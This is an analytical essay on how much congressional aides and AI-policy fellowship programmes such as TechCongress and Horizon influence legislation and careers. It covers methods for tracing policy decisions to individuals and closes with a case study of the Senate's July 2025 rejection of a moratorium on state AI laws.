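An aide's effect on an office's output also seems to end as soon as the aide leaves. Kao and Ji can't detect any remaining effect, even in the quarter of departure. They conclude that aides matter through the work they do while in the office, not through lasting changes to how it runs. Montgomery and Nyhan's argument rests partly on the opposite assumption, that aides have a lasting influence on former employers. Both could be right if the old and new offices stay in touch through the aide, since that would make them more alike without raising the number of bills in either. Kao and Ji's result is discouraging for someone who wants to turn a member into a long-term champion of AI safety, although a count of bills would hardly reflect a change in the member's views on AI.

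### Whether aides change what offices work on

Most people who worry about AI catastrophe expect to write different bills from the runner-up for the job, not more of them. The number of bills doesn't measure that difference, but two other findings help.

Political scientists can place bills and members on a scale by looking at who votes with whom. The main dimension runs from left to right, and Kao and Ji attribute about 70 per cent of the differences between offices in where their bills fall on it to the members. Within each party, staff seem to pull the most extreme members back towards the middle, but this result is fragile and almost disappears when Kao and Ji use another method of placing the bills.

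On the scale's other dimension, which Kao and Ji interpret as covering less partisan issues, staff account for 78 per cent of the differences between offices and 84 per cent of those between offices of the same party. They suggest that members follow their voters closely on questions that divide the parties and leave more to staff on the rest. If so, an aide with strong views on how to test AI models might have a lot of discretion, as long as the subject does not become partisan.

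This is the study's most encouraging estimate for an AI policy aide, but there are reasons for caution. The second dimension is the pattern that remains in votes after accounting for the left-right divide. Scholars have struggled to interpret it, and nobody has shown that AI bills fall along it. The estimates also use only bills that reached a recorded vote, and they assume that an aide's influence over what bills say is proportional to the number of bills the aide adds. AI also may not remain a low-profile issue, given Jacobson and colleagues' doubts about its early bipartisanship.

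In *Exit Strategy*, Shepherd and You (2019) used records of congressional staff from 2001 to 2014 to identify 4,520 who later became lobbyists. Offices that employed a future lobbyist were more productive, particularly in the House and particularly in the aide's last term. They also held more meetings with lobbying firms and sponsored more bills on health, the environment and domestic commerce, subjects popular with lobbying clients.

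Shepherd and You think that aides work harder, and on more marketable subjects, to impress future employers. As evidence, they show that the last-term rise appears only among aides who had some control over when they left, not among those whose boss died or unexpectedly lost an election. But this result also fits the explanation that success causes departures, since an aide who has just helped pass a big health bill may get a good job offer and take it. Aides forced out by a death or defeat wouldn't show the rise in that case either.

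Either way, the study is the best statistical evidence here that an aide's own interests can affect which subjects an office takes up. Shepherd and You also checked whether productive offices were more likely to hire future lobbyists, and concluded that this didn't explain the results. If the hope of a job in health lobbying can lead to more health bills, concern about AI could plausibly lead to more AI bills. But the hope of a lobbying job could also work against safety, because AI companies have far more money to hire former aides than the groups that worry about catastrophe. An ambitious aide might learn about AI in order to be useful to the companies.

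Other evidence also suggests that aides learn skills they expect to benefit from. Staff are more likely to train in overseeing the executive branch when their jobs are secure or when their party takes the presidency, which opens up jobs in the administration. Without those jobs, expertise in oversight has too little value outside Congress for many aides to acquire it without a subsidy. The same may be true of knowing how to check whether an agency is testing AI models properly.

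### What a bill count misses

Kao and Ji's study credits an office with every bill that its member cosponsors from the day of introduction. The average office received credit for 16.3 bills a quarter. Across 435 members, that comes to about 28,000 credits a year, nearly three times the roughly 10,000 bills that Congress as a whole produces. Many of those credits must therefore go to offices that shared the work or just agreed to add a name. Finding allies is part of an aide's job, but it is different work from writing a bill.

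Counting bills also doesn't measure what they would do. A bill that required safety tests for advanced models would count the same as one that stopped states from requiring them. An aide who talked a member out of introducing a harmful AI bill would lower the office's count.

The Legislative Effectiveness Score is better, because it gives more weight to bills that advance and less to commemorative ones. But Crosson and colleagues point out that it leaves out amendments, obstruction and behind-the-scenes work on other members' bills. They say that including amendments barely changes which kinds of member look effective. Leaving out amendments matters more for AI policy, because a clause on model testing will probably have to be part of a larger bill. An aide who got two sentences into such a bill as an amendment could have done the most important work of their career without raising the member's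 score, which would have risen if the aide had instead written three bills that had no chance of passing.

These estimates leave out committee staff. Montgomery and Nyhan excluded them because their records usually don't show which party a committee aide worked for. Kao and Ji cite a 2023 study by Emily Ommundsen that found committees with more experienced staff produce more legislation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one aide.

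The findings carry over even less well to junior staff in agencies. Kao and Ji mention some research on officials, including work on randomly assigned tax collectors in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Tax revenue is easy to count, and random assignment gives a much cleaner comparison than aides choosing their own moves. The effect of a junior official at the Bureau of Industry and Security who corrects a definition in a draft chip rule is harder to measure. The agency publishes the rule under its own name after lawyers, other departments and political appointees have all changed it, and the only record of the official's contribution may be the comments on an early draft.

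## What fellowships produce and where fellows go next

Payroll records can't show what newcomers do each day or where they work after leaving Congress. Fellowship programmes know more about both because they choose the newcomers, stay in touch with them and have funders who want to see results.

TechCongress has placed about 140 technologists in congressional offices since its first class in 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places specialists in AI, biotechnology and similar fields in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years. *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists salaries from $78,000 for junior fellows to more than $190,000 for senior ones. Horizon pays the fellows, so a host office gets a full-time specialist without paying a salary.

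A fellowship programme as a whole may add a good deal, because an office without its fellow might have nobody to do the work. Any one fellow adds less, since another finalist could usually take their place.

### Letters, hearings and a few bills

*TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018) gives the fullest account of what fellows do. Shorr interviewed ten TechCongress fellows and seven senior staff who supervised them, and asked the fellows which tools they had used to get something done.

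| Tool | Fellows who mentioned it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Letters from a member to an agency or company | 7 |
| Hearings | 6 |
| Meetings in the office | 5 |
| Roundtables | 3 |
| Internal memos and reports | 3 |
| Bills | 2 |
| Resolutions, amendments, commissioned studies, finding information quickly | 1 each |

A letter to a company is a more direct way to change its behaviour than a clause in a bill, because Congress doesn't have to pass anything, but the company can ignore the letter. The fellows disagreed about how much letters achieve. One thought they shamed people into acting, while another said an office that really cared about something should legislate.

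The low figure for bills partly reflects timing. Five of the ten were still in their fellowships, and Shorr had waited only until their third month to interview them. Shorr attributes the figure to how hard bills are to write and pass, and how long they take. Applicants should probably expect to spend more of their year on letters, hearing preparation and meetings than on drafting AI law.

The table shows how many fellows used each tool, but not how often they used it or whether anything changed as a result. It also has no row for some of the more interesting work, which a count of bills would leave out too. One fellow called other offices that were pushing technology proposals the fellow considered misguided, and sometimes talked them out of it. Another noticed within a month that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. In meetings with lobbyists, supervisors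 also valued having someone who could tell when a technical claim was wrong.

Shorr says that the project, unlike most evaluations, "did not focus on judging performance or probing for weakness". TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, helped set the questions, and Shorr put suggestions for improving how the programme runs in a separate, confidential report. Shorr still calls the programme's success "clearly evident", citing its placements, its reputation, the fellows' productivity and the satisfaction of fellows and host offices. Satisfaction is weak evidence, since few managers will complain about a skilled worker who costs them nothing. Two supervisors did compare TechCongress fellows favourably with fellows from other programmes, which is slightly more informative because the other fellows were also free.

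The interviews are more useful as a description of what makes a fellow effective. Fellows knew far more about technology than their offices could use. One of the fellows with the most policy experience credited their success not to engineering knowledge but to a background in activism, which had taught them to break problems into small pieces. Another warned against overconfidence on technical subjects outside one's speciality. A finalist who understands AI models well may still have no advantage over one who is better at spotting what an office can do this month.

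TechCongress's current claims are more impressive but self-reported. It says its fellows helped organise the Senate hearing at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified, and helped draft a House report on technology monopolies. It also credits them with driving the enactment of a law against imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang. The subcommittee might well have wanted to hear from Altman anyway, since he testified six months after the release of ChatGPT. The fellow may have improved the questions or the choice of witnesses, but TechCongress's one-line claim doesn't specify.

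More recent fellows have had AI in their portfolios. TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists one working on AI and science policy for Senator Mike Rounds, and another, Lauren Luo, covering AI, privacy, antitrust and consumer protection for Senator Amy Klobuchar. These assignments show that fellows can get roles involving AI policy, but not what they did in them.

Fellows also don't fully control what they work on. Horizon says that host organisations supervise and direct all of its fellows' work, and it gave the same reply in the Washington Examiner when criticised for its links to effective altruism. If so, a fellow who worries about catastrophe can have a direct effect mainly by choosing a host that already wants to do something about it. Most Horizon fellows get more than one offer, so they have some choice. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026)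 describes how Victoria Houed applied to TechCongress in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection, but ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House. That was a more powerful office than most newcomers could hope for.

### From free fellow to paid staff

TechCongress' theory of impact for the whole programme, as Shorr describes it, is that fellows' good work will convince congressional offices to create permanent posts for technology specialists. The clearest success is when a host office hires its fellow, which had happened twice by 2018, in the offices of Senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz. According to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers*, 35 of its first 130 fellows (27 per cent) have become full-time congressional staff.

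An office's decision to hire a fellow is better evidence that the fellow was useful than a compliment is, because offices have small budgets and many applicants. But it shows only that the fellow was useful for the office's purposes, which may differ from the fellow's own. It also doesn't show that the office created a post, since the fellow may have filled a vacancy, such as a legislative assistant's, that would otherwise have gone to somebody else.

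Congress still has very few people who work only on AI. In October 2026, Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that apparently no House member had a personal staffer who worked only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to recruit the first, and even that post was a fellowship. Counting only full-time AI staffers is a demanding test of TechCongress's theory, since an aide who spends half the week on AI is still an improvement on one who knows nothing about it. The count also doesn't show how little expertise Congress would have had without the fellows.

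Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, broadly approves of technology fellowships, but in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* he asks why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise it could simply hire. His question suggests that free specialists could make offices less willing to pay for their own, a possibility TechCongress's theory leaves out. Some offices may hire their fellows while others ask for a new free one every January. TechCongress publishes a list of host offices, so a researcher could look up who handled technology in each office after the fellow left, and who paid that person.

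### Fellows compared with finalists

To find out whether a fellowship changes someone's career, researchers need to know what similar people did without one. Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025), in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, made this comparison for four American programmes, none of which is about AI. The Presidential Management Fellows Program brought people with advanced degrees into federal agencies. Govern For America places graduates in state and local government, Foster America works on child welfare, and the Public Rights Project places lawyers in public offices.

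The data cover 2,141 people in 17 cohorts, some of them fellows and the rest finalists who reached the last stage of selection but didn't take part. Linos and colleagues used job histories that the company Revelio Labs compiles from public professional profiles. The histories cover each person's work and education for up to ten years before the fellowship and up to nine years after they applied.

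They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. In an invented example, 20 per cent of future fellows and 25 per cent of finalists had government jobs before applying, and 75 and 50 per cent had them later. The fellows' share rose by 55 percentage points and the finalists' by 25, so the estimated effect is 30 points. Comparing changes removes the effect of any constant difference between the groups, such as fellows always having been somewhat more drawn to public service.

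In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to work in government. The gap then shrank but was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began, which is six or seven years after these one- or two-year fellowships ended. Sciepura, Wall and Linos (2025) report the same main result in the version published in *Public Administration Review* that July.

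Fellows and finalists differed in where they worked. Finalists were 12 percentage points more likely than fellows to work in education or academia, 7 points more likely to work in professional services such as consulting or law, and 6 points more likely to work elsewhere in the private sector. Fellows weren't noticeably more likely than finalists to have a job or to be in graduate school.

Of the finalists who did not receive a fellowship, 57 per cent still worked in government at some point in the years that followed. The 30-point gap between fellows and finalists is measured year by year, so adding it to the 57 per cent does not give the share of fellows who ever worked there. A finalist who worked for a city for one year counts towards the 57 per cent, but narrows the gap only in that year. Together, the two figures suggest that a fellowship gets some people into government who would never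 have gone, and gets others there sooner or for longer. The 57 per cent is the more useful figure for someone who has just been rejected.

### How good the comparison is

Finalists are a much better comparison group than the general public, because they also wanted a fellowship and nearly got one. But who became a fellow wasn't random. Depending on the programme, finalists received either no offer or no placement. Selection panels turned some of them down, perhaps because they seemed less committed to public service or less suited to it. Others may have failed to interest an agency, or lost interest after a better offer from a law firm. All of these would make the fellowship look more effective than it was. It could also look less effective than it was, if some finalists dropped out because they had already found a permanent government job.

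The long job histories help somewhat, because they would show whether future fellows were already moving towards government work before they applied, but they don't record what a panel noticed at interview. People also tend to apply for fellowships when they are about to change direction, so two applicants with identical histories may have different plans.

Online profiles are also an imperfect record, because some people don't keep one and others stop updating theirs once they have a secure job. These gaps matter only if they are more common in one group, either former fellows or finalists. They could be more common among finalists, who don't have a prestigious fellowship to add.

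Linos and colleagues can't say why the effect lasts. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Linos pointed to a simpler application process, the support of a cohort, and prestige. If the fellowship mainly helps applicants get past a slow and confusing hiring system, an ordinary government job should do just as well for anyone who can get one. If the main benefit is the cohort or the prestige, the fellowship offers something an ordinary job lacks.

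The direction of this result probably carries over to AI policy better than its size. Some of the programmes Linos and colleagues studied let an agency hire a fellow directly at the end of the placement, which must account for part of the early gap. A congressional fellow usually has to wait for a vacancy, in practice one in an office of the right party. AI specialists also have unusually well-paid alternatives, so more of the unsuccessful finalists for an AI fellowship may end up in industry, which would make the fellowship's effect larger.

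The outcome Linos and colleagues measure is also too narrow, because it counts only jobs in federal, state or local government. A finalist who joined a think tank and spent five years on AI testing standards would count as someone who didn't enter government. The Trump administration has since dismantled the Presidential Management Fellows Program, so recent graduates who want federal careers have lost one of the routes that produced these results.

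### Retention figures from AI programmes

TechCongress and Horizon publish the share of former fellows who stay in broadly related work, but neither has published a comparison of this kind.

TechCongress's founder told Roll Call that two-thirds of its graduates move into public service and nonprofit organisations. Horizon says in its 2026 advertisement, as it did in the one for the previous cohort, that over 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to full-time roles in policy and government. Earlier, when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, reported that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service.

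| Group | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TechCongress fellows | Became congressional staff | 27% |
| TechCongress graduates | Moved into public service or nonprofits | about 67% |
| Horizon alumni | Moved into full-time policy or government roles | over 90% |
| Finalists in Linos and colleagues' study | Worked in government at some point, with no fellowship | 57% |

The other rows can't be read as effects, because more than half of the finalists in the last row got into government without the programme's help. Horizon's applicants complete written questions, interviews, reference checks and a paid work test, so those who reach the final stage must want very much to work in policy. A published rate of 90 per cent could reflect a fellowship effect of about 5 points, if 85 per cent of the unsuccessful finalists got policy jobs anyway, or 40 points, if only 50 per cent did.

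For the same reason, Horizon's higher rate doesn't show that it is the more effective programme. Horizon has also placed fellows only since 2022, so few of its alumni can have finished more than about three years ago, whereas some TechCongress alumni finished nearly a decade ago. This may matter because, in Linos and colleagues' study, the gap between fellows and finalists was widest at the start.

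The two programmes also have somewhat different aims. In *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, Khan describes the fellowship partly as a chance for people to find out whether policy suits them. An engineer who finds after a year that it doesn't and returns to industry has learned something valuable without giving up much, but is counted as a failure in a retention rate.

How many fellows count as working in public service also depends on how the term is defined. Wagstaff, who wrote *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026), spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024, and now advises Oregon State University's libraries on AI. A broad definition would include Wagstaff's current job because a state university is a public institution, but Linos and colleagues would probably classify it as academia.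 A broad definition of "policy" could likewise include the government affairs office of an AI company.

Some participants say what they think would have happened otherwise. One person who attended a Horizon workshop doubted that they would have moved into policy without it, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026). All the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. But Horizon chose the workshop participant's comment for an advertisement, and the fellows had reason to be grateful to Horizon. Founders Pledge recommended the organisation but thought it was too early to judge its effect on careers with any confidence.

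A proper comparison would not be very hard to make, because Horizon knows who its finalists were and could look up where they work now. The difficulty is the small sample, since Horizon planned to place only 35 fellows in 2026. If 90 per cent of them stayed in policy, compared with 57 per cent of 35 similar finalists, the difference would be too large to put down to chance. If the finalists' rate were 80 per cent, one cohort would be too small to tell, and Horizon would have to combine several years of data.

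The Horizon Institute for Public Service may not have much reason to separate AI policy from other technology policy when it measures where fellows go. Its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026) gives the core goal of its fellowship and career accelerator as maximising the number of career transitions into technology policy. The job includes surveys and measuring outcomes. A programme with that goal will naturally count transitions, and a move into broadband policy adds as much to the total as a move into testing AI models for dangerous capabilities.

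### Whether fellows reach posts with authority

Retention is only the first factor in the indirect value of a policy job. In the worked example, with the other middle figures unchanged, a fellowship that raised the chance of staying in policy by 30 percentage points would add about 0.003 major decisions. If that increase later shrank to 10 points, the fellowship would add about 0.001. Both results also depend on guesses about the later factors, which the comparison with finalists doesn't help estimate.

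Job titles give a rough idea of how far people get at first. Of the five fellows from TechCongress's 2025 class who became staff, two are legislative assistants, one is a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis, and two work for committees. Rahul Hebbar, a professional staff member on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, covers export controls on emerging technology. People in these posts draft text and prepare members, and the fellows reached them after about a year in Congress, without working their way up from answering the mail. That is an advantage for anyone who expects the decisive choices on AI to come soon. But TechCongress recruits early-career and mid-career technologists, so fellows had already spent some of the time they saved in Congress building a career elsewhere.

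AI is at most a small part of the portfolio for two of the five. Dhruv Kathuria covers emerging technologies for Representative Jan Schakowsky, along with labour, trade, manufacturing, consumer protection and telecommunications. Joshua Chavez covers defence technology, cybersecurity, telecommunications and trade.

The evidence on later careers consists of individual stories and lists of employers. Houed went from the Speaker's office to the Commerce Department, where she worked on AI policy and strategy. Horizon says that people who attended a workshop the year before now work at or are affiliated with the White House science office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several think tanks. Readers can infer little about people's authority from where they work, since the Center employs both those who decide what to test and administrative staff. Neither programme reports what share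 of its alumni can make or block a decision about AI.

An election can also change who has authority, whatever the fellowship did. Irwin points out that the majority party hires most of the committee staff who supply Congress with technical knowledge. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers that month. Some alumni who work for Republican committee chairs will probably lose their jobs in January, while those with Democratic experience will have more jobs to apply for. If TechCongress's retention rate changes next year, the election may be why. Finalists of both parties face the same change in control, which is another reason to track them.

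### What happens to the original purpose

Shorr's interviews contain the best evidence on how working in Congress changes people, although Shorr wasn't looking for it. The published interview guide has no question about whether the fellow's own aims had shifted.

Accounts of fellowships repeatedly describe adapting to the office. One fellow described the job as finding out what the member is interested in, then working out where one's own knowledge fits. A supervisor said that fellows often lack a "political filter", meaning they ask whether a policy is an improvement but not whether anyone back home will read about it. Another fellow said that most members and staff avoid pressing companies or agencies harder than their party usually does, and that anyone who goes further should expect pushback. A third arrived thinking that people in government only pretended to work, but came to see their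 endless conversations as a way of weighing competing views before advising someone powerful.

Most of this is ordinary learning on the job. An aide who can't tell what is practical will achieve nothing, however sincere they are. Supervisors also wanted fellows to bring their own ideas, and one senior staffer thought the most successful fellows pushed their offices somewhat. Houed told Roll Call that seniority, committee seats and leadership posts counted for more than good ideas, which is useful for an idealist to learn early.

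The same habits could also gradually weaken people's original reasons for taking the job. Someone who arrives wanting compulsory tests for dangerous models might be working happily on a voluntary reporting scheme two years later. They may still want the tests but have learned that the scheme is the most that can pass, or they may have stopped thinking about the tests because nobody around them mentions them. Their work would look the same in either case. The pressure is probably stronger in some offices than in others. Irwin reports that most Republican politicians are reluctant to discuss the risks of an industry so close to President Trump.

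Measuring this would require a record of what each fellow wanted at the start, and many never set out to prevent a catastrophe. When Shorr wrote, TechCongress had no preference about which technology issues offices took up, as long as they took up some. Khan now lists its focus areas as climate and energy, government innovation, and science and research. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows span the ideological spectrum and that it takes no policy positions. The fellows Founders Pledge interviewed all planned to continue in public service, but they could do so without working on AI again.

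Houed hoped to work on consumer protection. She has since worked on broadband, competition and AI strategy, and most recently at a nonprofit that tries to make government more effective. A list of jobs can't show whether she was following one idea the whole time or changing her mind at every step.

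## Tracing a policy decision back to the people who worked on it

A list of Houed's jobs also can't show whether anything turned out differently because she held them. To find that out, an evaluator has to start with a particular decision and work backwards to the people who influenced it. The evaluator then has only one case and no control group, so they have to use emails, drafts, dates and interviews to infer what would have happened without those people.

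Most methods for tracing a policy decision back to the people who worked on it come from people who evaluate campaigns for charities and foundations. *Evaluating advocacy* (Naeve, Fischer-Mackey et al., 2017) reviewed 56 impact evaluations of advocacy programmes. All 56 examined attempts to change how individuals or groups behave, not policy. Political scientists' experiments on legislators fill only part of the gap, because each one tested a single tactic, such as a phone call, while a real campaign uses many at once.

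### Contribution analysis

The European Evaluation Society uses "attribution" for claims about how much of a change an organisation caused, and "contribution" for claims that it helped, without saying how much. Contribution analysis tests the second kind of claim. *Monitoring and evaluation of policy influence and advocacy* (Tsui, Hearn and Young, 2014) describes six steps for doing this, following the evaluator John Mayne. Suppose a think-tank researcher writes a memo in favour of compulsory safety tests for AI models, and a senator who had seemed undecided then votes for them. Contribution analysis would test the claim that the memo contributed to the senator's vote.

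1. Set the question. The evaluator asks whether the memo helped to win the senator's vote, decides how certain the answer needs to be, and checks that the claim is plausible for an effort of this size. A four-page memo might sway one undecided senator, but it is very unlikely to have swayed the whole chamber.
2. Write down the theory of change and its risks. The researcher sent the memo to a legislative assistant, who read it and briefed the senator, who found it convincing. Any of these steps could have failed.
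3. Collect the evidence that already exists for each step, such as the researcher's email, the assistant's calendar and the senator's speeches.
4. Put together the story of how the memo contributed, and look for weak links and other influences. There may be proof that the researcher and the assistant met, but none that the assistant passed the argument on. The senator's party leader may also have asked for a yes vote that week.
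5. Look for more evidence where the story is weak, for example by asking the assistant what they told the senator.
6. Revise the story, and return to step 4 if it is still unconvincing.

Naeve and colleagues add that an evaluator who can't discount the other explanations should conclude that there is no defensible case. This rule matters because the people who know most about a campaign usually worked on it and want to believe it influenced the decision. But the six steps don't specify how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

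### The four tests of process tracing

Process tracing is a way of testing a causal claim about a single case by asking what evidence to expect if each rival explanation were true. Political scientists developed it in the late 1970s to study historical events. For each piece of evidence, the evaluator judges how likely they would be to find it if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Combining these two judgements gives four standard tests, which Tsui and colleagues take from the political scientist David Collier.

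A straw in the wind is evidence that fits the claim slightly better than it fits rival explanations. For example, the senator's office subscribes to the think tank's newsletter, but so do many offices that ignored the memo.

A hoop test is a test that a claim must pass to remain plausible. To have influenced the senator's vote, the memo must have reached the office before the senator decided how to vote. Arriving in time is only weak evidence of influence, because dozens of other memos did too.

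A smoking gun is evidence that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false, such as a message in which the assistant tells the senator that the memo settled the matter. Finding one almost proves the claim, but not finding one weakens it only slightly, because a lot of advice in Congress is spoken.

Doubly decisive evidence confirms a claim if it is found and refutes the claim if it is not. An example would be finding the memo listed in a complete and honest log of the office's reasons for every vote. Political offices hardly ever keep such logs, so evaluators usually have to combine several weaker tests.

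The method can also produce unwelcome answers. Naeve and colleagues describe an evaluation of an Oxfam campaign for free universal health care in Ghana, for which Gavin Stedman-Bryce interviewed 21 people and examined about 50 documents. He found strong evidence that the campaign's main report had led the authorities to correct their calculation of the national insurance scheme's results, which they had grossly overstated. But he found no effect on support for free universal care before the next elections.

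A related approach, the general elimination method, lists every possible cause and rules them out one by one. Michael Quinn Patton used it to evaluate a nine-month campaign, costing more than $2 million, to influence a US Supreme Court decision. After interviewing 45 people directly involved in the campaign or the case and reviewing court papers and scholarship, Patton concluded that the campaign had contributed significantly to the decision. The method depends on a complete list of causes, but an evaluator would not know to include some of them, such as a private conversation between two judges.

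### Putting probabilities on the evidence

Evaluators can also express the tests in numbers with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose an evaluator initially puts the probability that the memo changed the senator's vote at 0.3. The senator then repeats the memo's argument in a speech. The evaluator thinks the probability of the senator doing so was 0.6 if the memo mattered and 0.2 if it didn't, since the senator could have heard the argument elsewhere.

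memo mattered and senator repeats the argument: 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18

memo didn't matter and senator repeats it anyway: 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14

probability that the memo mattered, given the speech: 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14) = 0.18 / 0.32 = 0.56

The speech raises the probability from less than a third to just over half. The next table applies the same formula to the four tests, starting from 0.30 each time. All the figures are invented.

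| Test | Chance of the evidence if the memo mattered | Chance if it didn't | Probability after finding it | Probability after looking and not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The result depends heavily on the starting probability. Most memos change nothing, so 0.05 may be a fairer starting point than 0.30, and the speech would then raise the probability only to 0.14. A second speech with the same argument would add almost no evidence, because senators repeat themselves whether or not a memo inspired them. Applying the formula again is an easy mistake that would count the same evidence twice and raise the probability from 0.56 to 0.79.

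### The fight over state AI laws

The best-documented recent case in AI policy is the Senate's rejection of a ban on state AI laws in July 2025. The House had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI regulations for ten years. In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz had to show that the moratorium was a budget matter, so he tied it to federal money for broadband and AI. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), this backfired. Opponents warned that states could lose their share of the full $42 billion broadband fund, not just the $500 million set aside for AI.

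The opposition was broad. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* adds more than 140 civil society groups, which the nonprofit Demand Progress organised.

Attention turned to Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. She wanted to protect state laws on children's safety online and her state's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of musicians' voices. Her position changed twice within about a day. The early dates below come from Axios' *Scoop* (2025), and most of the times on 30 June come from Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* in The Verge.

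| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 June | Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul ask the Republican leader to remove the moratorium |
| 27 June | After failed talks with Cruz, Blackburn's office says she will offer an amendment to strip it out |
| 29 June | Blackburn and Cruz agree on a five-year version with exemptions |
| 29 June, 9:55 pm | The Institute for Law and AI publishes an analysis of the new text |
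| 30 June, morning | Conservative activist Mike Davis attacks the deal on Steve Bannon's show, and Bannon then speaks to Blackburn |
| 30 June, 2 pm | A technology lobbyist hears that Blackburn will try to strip the moratorium after all |
| 30 June, 6 pm | Bannon announces on air that she has abandoned the deal |
| 30 June, 8 to 9 pm | Blackburn confirms it, then files an amendment with Democrat Maria Cantwell |
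| 1 July, about 4 am | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium |

*The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), an analysis from the legal research group Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), argued that the deal would probably not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The new text exempted them only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act applies almost entirely to AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. Arnold and Bullock also noticed a comma suggesting that this condition applied to every exemption on the list, not just the last.

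Supporters of the deal disagreed. In *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, the R Street Institute, the think tank where the moratorium originated, described the new text as simply naming more kinds of law that states could keep.

On 30 June a coalition of more than 130 child-safety and consumer groups argued, much as LawAI did, that many of the exempted laws burden AI systems by design, because states had passed them to deal with problems that algorithms created. The coalition's statement appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, added that the senators had not consulted it when writing the text.

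### Why Blackburn changed her mind

LawAI's influence is one possible explanation. It passes the obvious hoop test, since the analysis came out 22 hours before Blackburn publicly withdrew. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that advocacy groups picked up the analysis on Monday and passed it to Senate leaders. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Blackburn as later citing "problems with the language".

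Her remark is only straw-in-the-wind evidence. Dozens of groups had complained about the language by then, and "problems with the language" may have been a polite reason to give for leaving the deal. If the remark had a probability of 0.8 with LawAI's influence and 0.6 without it, it would raise a starting probability of influence from 0.30 to only 0.36. Smoking-gun evidence would show that Blackburn or one of her aides had read the analysis and acted on it, and none has become public.

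There is better evidence that LawAI influenced other opponents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, issued on 30 June, quotes more than 20 critics. One of them, the National Women's Law Center Action Fund, worried about generally applicable laws "such as facial recognition laws or data protection laws". The exact phrase appears in Arnold and Bullock's analysis from the night before. It is much more likely that one group borrowed from the other, or that both used the same source, than that two lawyers wrote it independently.

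The child-safety groups may have mattered more to Blackburn than any lawyer. Transformer, citing Politico, reports that she accepted the deal partly because she thought it would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act. If child-safety groups rejected the deal, it could no longer win her much credit on that issue. The forum post *Senate Strikes Potential AI Moratorium* quotes her withdrawal statement, in which she called the language unacceptable "to those who need these protections the most". This fits the explanation well, though she would probably have mentioned children whatever her reason.

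Bannon and Davis claimed credit for the reversal. Bannon told Nguyen that he had promised Blackburn his audience's support if she backed out. Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists also told Nguyen that the two men were entirely responsible for the outcome. Bannon certainly had access to Blackburn, because he announced her decision two hours before she did. But she could have already made up her mind and told him early because he was an ally.

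Blackburn's spokesperson disputed that Bannon had persuaded her, but this is weak evidence because few senators' offices would admit that a podcaster had changed the senator's vote. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, said that events had gone basically as Bannon and Davis described. An account like his is usually more reliable than theirs, because he was crediting rivals rather than himself. However, he then sent Nguyen a link to Bannon's own show, so he may not have been an independent witness.

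It is also possible that nobody really changed Blackburn's mind. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* describes her as one of four Republican senators who vocally opposed the moratorium from the start of the Senate debate. Two days before the deal she was planning to strip out the moratorium, and a day after the deal she did. If so, the question is why she made the deal, and any serious objection might have been enough to end it.

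The timing counts against the explanation that she saw the deal was going to lose, because on Monday morning people on both sides thought Cruz had the votes. That explanation fits the other Republicans' behaviour much better. They were waiting to see whether President Trump would back the moratorium, and he said nothing specific about it in public, as Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) points out. In Associated Press' *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*, Davis says he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, while Cruz says Trump told him that night that the compromise was "a terrific agreement".

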